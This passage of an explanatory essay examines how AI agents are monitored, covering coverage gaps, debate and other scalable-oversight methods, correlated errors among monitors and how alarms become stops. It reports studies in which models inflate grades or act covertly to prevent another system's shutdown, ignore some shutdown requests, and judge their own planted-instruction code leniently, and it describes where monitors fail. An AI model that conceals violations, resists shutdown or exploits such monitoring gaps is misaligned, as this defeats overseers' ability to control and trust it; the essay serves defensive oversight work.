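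OpenAI still uses both monitoring and architectural controls. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. It also trains those models without live internet access, and cites the current state of monitoring as one reason.

### Actions that nobody watches

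In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, list six claims about a developer's monitors that independent evaluators should test. The first is coverage, where the developer should show that monitors run in every setting where it uses its models internally.

Small gaps in coverage add up over a long task, as McCann's argument about boundaries suggests. If each action has a 1% chance of going unwatched, the chance of at least one unwatched action in n actions is

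1 − 0.99^n

The chance of at least one unwatched action is 63% over 100 actions and more than 99.9% over the complaints agent's 1,000. Better coverage only delays the problem. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic escaped its monitor. At 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 actions is again about 63%.

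These numbers sound worse than they are, because they count unwatched actions and almost all of those are harmless. The expected number of harmful actions that go unwatched in a task is

n × h × u

where h is the share of actions that are harmful and u is the share that go unwatched. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and 1% go unwatched, a 1,000-action task has an expected 0.001 unseen harmful actions, or one in every thousand tasks. A company that ran 20,000 such tasks a year would expect about 20.

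This calculation assumes that harmful actions are no more common in unmonitored traffic, which may well be false. The traffic that OpenAI's monitor did not cover came mainly from custom or local setups. Such gaps probably leave whole sessions unmonitored rather than scattered single actions, and an unusual setup may also lack the usual limits. If half of all harmful actions fell in the unmonitored 1%, the company would expect 0.05 unseen harmful actions per task, or about 1,000 a year. That is fifty times the earlier estimate.

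A monitor would also stop far fewer harmful actions if they were concentrated among the actions it doesn't cover. In the earlier example, the complaints company's monitor stopped about 77% of harmful actions, assuming it covered 98% of them. If it covered 98% of all actions but only half of the harmful ones, it would stop about 39% of harmful actions.

OpenAI had a gap of this kind in July 2026. The Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations, where agents were attempting attacks as part of the test, and OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running there. It has since extended monitoring to every evaluation of its most capable models. The complaints company could look for similar gaps by fully reviewing a random sample of tasks from the settings it doesn't normally monitor. If harmful actions were much more common in the sample than elsewhere, its overall coverage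 figure would be a poor guide to its risk.

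## Whether a weaker AI can judge a stronger one

A monitor that received every action would still have to judge each one correctly. This is hardest when the agent is more capable than the monitor, which is often the case when a laboratory monitors its newest system. Developers tend to trust older or smaller models most, which have a longer record and are less able to carry out a hidden plan. Bengio's Scientist AI, which is still unfinished, is meant to be both capable and trustworthy.

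A weaker AI may still be able to judge a stronger one, because checking is often easier than doing. A beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score when two champions have finished playing. Methods that people or weaker AI systems use to supervise more capable systems are called scalable oversight. Many of them try to replace a judgement the overseer can't make with one it can.

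### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making two AI systems argue before a judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The system that the judge decides gave the most useful true information wins, and the other loses.

Suppose two systems debate whether the complaints agent should send the email at action 600. The first says the address belongs to a courier. The second replies that it isn't on the company's list of couriers. The first says the list is out of date, and the second replies that somebody updated it yesterday. The judge only has to check the date of the update, which it can do without understanding the other 599 actions.

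The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth and exposing the other's errors. The debate can also stay short because it follows a single line of argument and a debater who abandons a point loses.

Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to show how far a weak judge might reach. Let H be a judge that can only do quick calculations, q the question, x the first debater's statement and y the second's reply. With one statement each, the first debater can win if

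there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

A judge who hears only one statement, x, can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claim being judged. If the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

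For example, two debaters might be asked to count the prime numbers below a million. The first states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

This result assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only a few pixels of each image. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the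 time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Much of the gain came from requiring the liar to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. Without this requirement, the honest debater won 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels. A judge of the complaints agent would need evidence that neither debater could forge, such as the mail provider's own records.

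Debate is also mainly a training method. Once developers have used it to train a model to answer honestly, the model can answer without a debate. Using debate as a blocking monitor would take much more computation, because each action would need its own debate. A complaints task with 1,000 actions would need 1,000 debates.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting example works because the second debater can always find the half that contains the error. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can insist that it is, split the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains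 a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but loses because working out which one would mean finding the factors, and no known method does that in a practical amount of time.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which also arose in practical debate experiments in 2020. An earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. That keeps debaters from hiding errors, but it loses much of the advantage of a short debate.

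In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the next round. A human judges the last claim. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction of the error right.

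Suppose the prover has hidden one flaw among ten claims and neither side can find it. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only guess where the flaw is, so it will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

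Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average score low. An honest prover can score higher, but only if its argument is "stable", meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, for some modest number ρ. A finding that most studies support a drug can be stable, because a few bad studies won't reverse the majority. An argument that an email is harmless only if 100 separate conditions all hold is much less stable, since a 1% doubt about each could add up to near-certainty that one of them fails. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. For a monitor, this is safer than accepting incorrect arguments, but it would block some useful work.

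The computation required also limits the method. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two smaller claims and more than 10 billion for ten, so debaters have to split each claim into very few parts. The guarantee is also an average over a known range of questions. A monitor that was right about 99.5% of a complaints agent's actions would still misjudge about five in a 1,000-action task, and someone who planted instructions on a web page would be trying to cause those errors. An early version of the proof contained an error, which three of its authors later found and corrected. The result is an advance on the 2018 theory, but it concerns idealised debaters, and language models may not debate as well as the theorem requires.

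### What happens with real judges

To test whether oversight works, researchers need to know the right answers. They often use sandwiching, in which the judge knows less than the AI system and a human expert knows enough to grade both. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same, varied the judge, and found that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges do so. This is discouraging for AI monitoring, because a company could afford to have an AI judge, but not a human, check every action.

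Other results are more favourable but depend on the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. The tasks were coding and logic problems that a program could mark. Debate helped in the three most capable of the five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, debate had no effect, and judges did much less checking of their own once a critic joined.

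Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. This helps the complaints company, which could run one critique of a suspicious email more easily than a long debate. The result is less encouraging for the theory, which relies on the extra rounds to let a weak judge handle harder questions.

Weak judges may also struggle to follow an argument between two capable systems. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of consultants. A cooperative format also removes the main protection of debate, which is each side's incentive to expose the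 other's errors or deception. It would therefore be a poor choice if the consultants might share an error or both try to mislead the judge.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. In the key experiment, published by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023, strong models sometimes outperformed the labels they had learned from. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability surprising. A likely explanation is that the strong model already understands much of the task, and the labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use.

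How well this works probably depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose a weak model mislabels 20% of the complaints agent's emails. If the errors are random, a strong model may learn the rule behind the other 80% and label emails more accurately than the weak model. But if the weak model labels an export harmless whenever the text mentions a courier, the errors follow a pattern, and the strong model may learn to make the same errors.

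*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model comment on the strong model's answer instead of labelling it, which is easier because the comment only has to suggest a useful correction. These comments improved strong models' results on tests of reasoning and alignment even without further training. After being trained on the better comments, strong models also did better on a test of following instructions and a test of difficult science questions. The results depended heavily on the quality of the comments, so the method still needs a way to filter out misleading ones.

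A company could use weak-to-strong training to build a capable monitor from a weak one it trusts. But it would be relying on the new monitor in the cases where it couldn't check the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this difficulty for AI systems that do safety research. On tasks that people can't supervise well, their approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so developers have to predict how training on easier tasks will carry over. If they are too optimistic, they may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

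### Measuring the gap

Engels and colleagues tried to put numbers on how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a game between a guard, which tries to catch or stop misbehaviour, and a usually stronger opponent that they call Houdini. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess. If the guard's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the guard's chance of winning is

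1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The guard has a 50% chance of winning if it and its opponent have equal ratings. It wins about 24% of games if the opponent is rated 200 points higher and 9.1% if the opponent is rated 400 points higher.

A model's rating at a particular game is different from its general ability, and Engels and colleagues propose a three-phase relation between them. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help, much as a toddler never wins at chess. Skill then rises in a straight line. Above a second level it stops rising, because perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw however clever they are. If g is general ability, g₁ and g₂ are the two levels, and E₁ is the rating of a player who can't play, skill in the middle phase is

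E₁ + α × (g − g₁)

where the slope α shows how much the game rewards general ability. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game, in which language models wrote programs that played against each other.

They then tested models in four games that resemble oversight, and measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first guard, with the number of steps that gave the best chance.

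| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer | Both sides improved, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Recognise hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Attackers improved quickly, guards slowly | 10.0% |
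| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improved, attackers hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but at 51.7% it is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

The backdoor result is the closest to the work of a real monitor, but the 10% figure needs qualifying. More capable attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. In the games that Engels and colleagues actually ran, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. The scoring also counts only missed backdoors, so a guard that flagged every program would never lose, even though the complaints company couldn't use it as a monitor.

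All four estimates also extend well beyond the data. The tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on the general scale, a span of 274 points, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points above it. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that skill never levels off. The debate tests used only 20 questions from each dataset.

Engels and colleagues list further limitations. They told models to behave deceptively, and a model that learned to deceive in training might do it differently. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability. The backdoors they tested were often obvious to people, while real ones can be spread across many files. Debaters might cooperate against the judge, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The wargames also depended on the habits of the AI narrator, which put the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma,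 into 12% of the stories. The percentages therefore only weakly predict how any actual monitor would perform. The finding that greater ability helps much more in some tasks than in others is more likely to hold for other systems.

### Chains of monitors

One way to handle a large capability gap is nested oversight, which divides it into smaller steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted if it passes and then checks the next. Every step has to succeed for the method to work.

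Let G be the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final system, and D the gap between them at the oversight task itself. If skill at the task rises one point for each point of general ability on both sides, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is

(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

Suppose G is 400 and the final system also starts 400 points ahead at the task. One step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps, each guard faces an opponent 200 points ahead and wins 24% of the time. Both guards must win, so the chain succeeds 5.8% of the time.

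If G is still 400 but the first guard and the final system are evenly matched at the task, one step gives a 50% chance of success. With two steps, each guard is 200 points ahead of its opponent and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps, each guard wins 85% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 52% of the time because there are more steps that can fail.

These cases differ in how a guard would do against an opponent of equal general ability. In the first case, they would be evenly matched. The next model is always a little better, however small the steps, so each guard is more likely to lose than to win, and extra steps only add chances to lose. In the second case, the guard would be 400 points ahead of an equally capable opponent. Smaller steps preserve more of that lead, which can outweigh the risk added by having more steps.

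With a general gap of 400, the formula implies that two steps beat one only if a guard is more than about 174 points ahead of an equally capable opponent, which means winning about 73% of their games. If added general ability helps one side more than the other, the guard's advantage also changes along the chain. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did, so two steps were best over a limited range of gaps and a single step was best beyond it.

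Even the better case, in which each chain has a 58% chance of succeeding, is far from safe. If a developer needed a new chain for each of five successive models, all five would succeed less than 7% of the time. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps as independent, but a later model may inherit a fault from the one that approved it.

They conclude that developers should look for oversight tasks that favour the guard, and architectural controls are one way to create them. If the complaints agent can write only to the address on the complaint, its monitor no longer has to spot a plausible but wrong recipient and can concentrate on the promises made in the email. In the first case above, a limit that made the task 200 points easier for the guard would raise the chance of success in one step from 9.1% to 24%. A company that removed its limits because its monitor worked well might therefore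 find that the monitor worked less well without them.

### Judges who already believe the answer

Human judges often expect the AI to be right, a weakness that the Elo model leaves out. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how people judge an AI system when they know it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

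In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then talked to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could change their answers. When the researchers asked the model directly beforehand, it got three of each person's four questions right, or 75%. After the conversations, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right.

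Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. This did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for a safety monitor. The improvement comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. It does fit an earlier study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which weak AI judges also benefited from debate mainly when the stronger model was wrong.

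People had more time and better resources in the second study. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again correct 75% of the time, and half also received a GPT-4-written list of points to check. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

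Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier, more hopeful experiment in which people and a model together outperformed either alone. They concluded that the people probably helped by knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

These studies used old models and non-expert judges, and they don't show that AI monitors have the same bias. But an AI judge that stops checking after reading a critique makes a similar mistake. The studies also show why accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. Someone who accepted every answer would have been 75% accurate in either study without catching any errors. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that approves everything is 99.99% accurate.

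### What developers use

These methods remain largely confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. A company might use one without disclosing it, but outsiders have no record of how well debate or nested oversight works on real agents. The monitors that developers have described mostly read an agent's actions and reasoning directly, without a debate or a chain of increasingly capable guards.

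Bodkin and colleagues think the quantity of AI output may overwhelm human overseers well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors regularly ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from an AI system. If they couldn't, work on that research would stop until they could. This would limit how far people can delegate their judgement, but it would slow development. A team might also understand a design without noticing a subtle flaw.

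Some developers already have models read much of the output of equally strong models. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first GPT-6 Astra had produced. A second copy is as capable as the first, but it probably has many of the same blind spots.

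## Whether several monitors fail independently

A company that doubts its monitor can add more of them. The complaints company might run five on every action and stop the action if any one of them raises an alarm. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations. If the monitors fail independently, the chance that all five miss the same violation is

0.1^5 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. This is the arithmetic behind the proposal for a network of agents that watch one another.

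Multiplying the monitors' miss rates is valid only if one monitor's misses are unrelated to another's. When several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

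Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It divides each safeguard's failures into a share β, which has a cause common to all the safeguards, and a remainder, which is independent. If each of n monitors misses a share q of violations, the share that they all miss is about

β × q + ((1 − β) × q)^n

If each monitor misses 10% of violations and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, two monitors would jointly miss 1.8% of violations, three 1.07% and five 1.0006%. Five monitors would miss about a thousand times more than if they failed independently. Adding monitors can't bring the rate below 1%, because it doesn't reduce the misses with a shared cause. After the third monitor, halving the fraction of misses with a shared cause would help far more than adding any number of monitors.

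The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every monitor, when a real one may affect only two out of five. It was also designed for equipment that nobody is trying to defeat. An agent that is avoiding detection, or a stranger who plants instructions on a web page, has a reason to look for whatever all the monitors miss, so a β measured on accidental errors may be too low for deliberate evasion.

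The figure of 1 in 100,000 also holds only if a single alarm stops an action. If three of the five monitors had to agree before the company stopped an action, even independent monitors would let through about 1 violation in 117. But acting on every alarm produces more wrong refusals. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for its own monitor, five independent monitors would block about 20 harmless actions per complaints task, compared with four for a single monitor. Knight and Leveson note that Swedish State Railways made a similar tradeoff when it ran two separately written signalling programs and had the signals turn red whenever the programs disagreed.

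### Programs written separately

Software engineers relied on the same multiplication of failure probabilities in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method assumes that teams who work separately make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a missile-defence program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, and all were told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

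The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. That is roughly ten times the 127 or so joint failures expected if versions with those individual failure rates had failed independently. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

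About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, some because programmers shared the same gap in understanding. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Multiplying the monitors' miss rates would then understate how often they all fail together, even if the monitors had nothing in common. Suppose a tenth of violations are hard to recognise, and each monitor misses 91% of those but only 1% of the others. Each monitor misses 10% of violations overall. Five such monitors would all miss about 6% of violations, because the hard ones are hard for every monitor.

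They also suggest that testing may remove the faults found in only one version and leave the shared ones. The same could easily happen with monitors, since developers fix the misses they know about and leave the ones nobody thought to test for.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that some critics had misdescribed it. The study had claimed only that extra versions may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

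The method has attracted new interest because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Extra versions, like extra monitors, add much reliability only if the models behind them make different mistakes.

### Mistakes that language models share

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this in 71 models that had each answered 14,042 questions. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among each question's three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13%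 by chance.

Using models from different suppliers removes only a small part of this overlap. In the larger set, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

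These percentages are not values of β. A monitor either flags an action or doesn't, so two monitors that both miss a violation always agree about it, and what matters is how often they miss the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that is closer to this question:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

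Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions rather than 1%. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

In a comparison of 130 models, grouped by ability, the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as the models became more capable. This complicates AI monitoring, because a company that wants better monitors will tend to choose the most capable models, whose mistakes are the most alike.

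A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect was weaker but still present after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. If the complaints agent mistakes a stranger's address for an internal one, a monitor built on a similar model is more likely to make the same mistake.

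Neither study tested monitors on real agents. Both relied heavily on exam questions, and Goel and colleagues point out that they found a correlation without establishing its cause. The studies are good evidence that models' errors overlap, but they aren't enough to determine β for a particular set of monitors.

The overlap is greatest when a model reviews its own work, which can also introduce a further bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The models were often more lenient when an action appeared as their own output earlier in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, where planted instructions had led to insecure code, approval was five times more likely when the code appeared as the model's own earlier output. Telling a model that it had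 written the code did not by itself produce the bias, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

The bias was much weaker or absent when other models or people had produced the action. A developer who tests a self-monitor on ready-made examples may therefore overestimate how well it works. Running the monitor in a fresh conversation removes this bias, but not the blind spots that two copies of a model share.

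### Monitors that protect the agent

A monitor might also collude with the system it monitors by recognising a violation and not reporting it. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different training, information and tasks. Collusion fails as soon as one participant reports it, and a system invited to collude can't easily tell whether the invitation is a test. Developers can also reward reporting and restrict communication between the systems.

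This argument depends on independence too. If each of five monitors had a 30% chance of reporting a violation and they acted independently, all five would stay silent about 17% of the time. If they were copies of one model and always acted alike, all five would stay silent 70% of the time. The growing similarity between capable models therefore weakens Drexler's case, but it doesn't refute it, because models that make the same mistakes on exams may still differ in whether they would conceal a violation.

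Some models protect other AI systems without being told to. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models routine jobs, such as grading another system's work, where an honest result would get that system shut down. All eight sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by inflating a grade. They did this more often when they had a good working history with the other system, and rates reached 99%.

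*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused such tasks, while the other models tended to act covertly. A company can respond to an open refusal but may never notice an inflated grade. Kahn also mentions Google DeepMind research in which models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the study of peer protection, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language.

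*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026) replicated the study with five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system, so a special loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation, and the cause is still unknown.

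The models in these tests had information about what would follow from a bad grade. The complaints company can withhold that kind of information, because a monitor can score a single email without information about whether an alarm could lead to the agent's shutdown. The tests also don't show several monitors agreeing to deceive a company. OpenAI's agents did coordinate during the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, but they were working agents, not monitors. Shared error currently seems to be the better-documented problem, and Khullar and colleagues observe that it can have much the same consequences as collusion even when the models aren't scheming.

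### Who checks the monitors

A second AI monitor could check the first, but then something has to check the second. Having them check each other isn't enough, because they may share a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby end the regress with a last layer of guards that contains no AI. They also ask how much "credit" a safety argument takes for the good behaviour of its AI components. At one extreme it takes none, so the other safeguards have to be sufficient by themselves. A company that removes its limits because its monitors work well moves towards the other extreme.

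Simple checks also have different weaknesses from language models. The blogger henryaj, in *You've got it*, compares Claude Code's monitored mode with a system that takes over a fighter jet when the pilot has blacked out and the plane is heading for the ground. That system detects one specific danger rather than acting as an inferior pilot, whereas a Claude model reviewing another Claude applies the same standard of good work as the model it reviews. This is a concern rather than a measured result, but it suggests an easy addition for the complaints company, which could count the customer records in every attachment and refuse any email with more than one. The text around the records wouldn't affect the count, though the monitor would still have to catch false promises.

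Giving the monitors different evidence also helps. If one monitor reads the agent's chain of thought and another receives only network records, a misleading explanation can affect only the first. Five monitors that read the same incomplete log will all miss whatever it leaves out, even if five different companies built them. Using monitors from several developers still helps protect against a fault in one company's training, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it reduces the overlap in their failures much less than one might expect.

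The company's staff can then test whether the monitors fail independently by planting known violations among the actions the monitors review. Suppose they plant 300. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, about three of the 300 should get past all five monitors, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If the monitors were independent, that chance would be 0.3%. A single violation missed by all five would therefore be strong evidence that the monitors are not independent.

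Confirming independence is much harder. To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 planted violations without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Planted violations also include only what somebody thought to plant. Staff would therefore have to read a sample of the real actions that all the monitors approved, though a sample can miss rare violations.

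### Whether architectural limits fail separately

Architectural controls should fail for different reasons than AI monitors do. The one-record token doesn't interpret the agent's email, so a persuasive message that deceives five language models has no effect on it. But a control and a monitor may depend on the same data, software or people.

The monitor and the checkpoint probably rely on the same recorded customer address, so if a clerk mistypes it, both will approve a message to a stranger. If they run under the same administrator account, anyone who steals its password can disable both. An engineer who misunderstands which data are confidential may put the same mistake into the token's permissions and the monitor's instructions. If a company has a language model write its checkpoint's code and uses a related model as the monitor, it may introduce the shared errors that the checkpoint was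 supposed to avoid.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that each work as intended, and that designers overlook these interactions when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. One of their examples is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when millions of Windows computers crashed from a common cause, a faulty update to the security software meant to protect them.

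Hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, and Knight and Leveson suggested that software might need equivalent methods. The complaints company could list the data, accounts, machines and people that each safeguard depends on, and separate any safeguards that share an item. For example, it could store the checkpoint's rules where the monitor's administrators can't change them.

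A restriction can remain valuable even when it shares some causes of failure with the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 11% of bad emails and the recipient check fails to stop 1% of them. If the two fail independently, about 0.11% of bad emails get through. If half of the check's failures come from wrongly recorded addresses that also cause the monitor to miss the email, about 0.55% get through. Without the check, 11% would get through. In the second case, the check stops 95% of the emails that the monitor misses, so b in the earlier formula for the leaks added by removing a restriction would be 95%, rather than the 99% that the company would get by testing the check separately. The company should therefore measure b on the emails that its monitor misses.

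## From a warning to a stop

A monitor can recognise a bad email and still fail to prevent the leak. The earlier estimate that the complaints company's monitor would stop about 77% of harmful actions assumed that 95% of the actions it recognised would be halted in time. But an email leaves within a second or so of the agent's command, so if the monitor only reads the log afterwards, it halts none of the bad emails it recognises.

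A correct alarm prevents harm only under five conditions:

1. The alarm comes early enough for a stop to take effect before the harm is irreversible.
2. Some person or program has the authority to act on it.
3. The stop works everywhere the agent's activity is running.
4. The agent cannot disable the alarm or the stop.
5. The operator is willing to bear the interruption.

Most of what it takes to turn a warning into a stop comes from architecture. The company needs a checkpoint that holds the email until there is a verdict. It also needs a way to stop the agent by cancelling its token from outside the virtual machine, using an account the agent can't reach. The authority and willingness to use these controls come from people, but willingness also depends on how precise the controls are, since refusing one email is far less disruptive than switching off every agent.

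In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

Asking the model to stop is not enough. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test, in which seven models received a total of 63,000 shutdown requests and failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of them, depending on the setting. Cancelling the token doesn't need the model's agreement, but it may not reach everything the agent has started. For example, an email the agent has already scheduled with the mail provider will still go out. Stopping halfway through a batch of corrections could also leave the customer database inconsistent,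 so the company needs a way to finish or undo the batch.

### Seventy minutes too late

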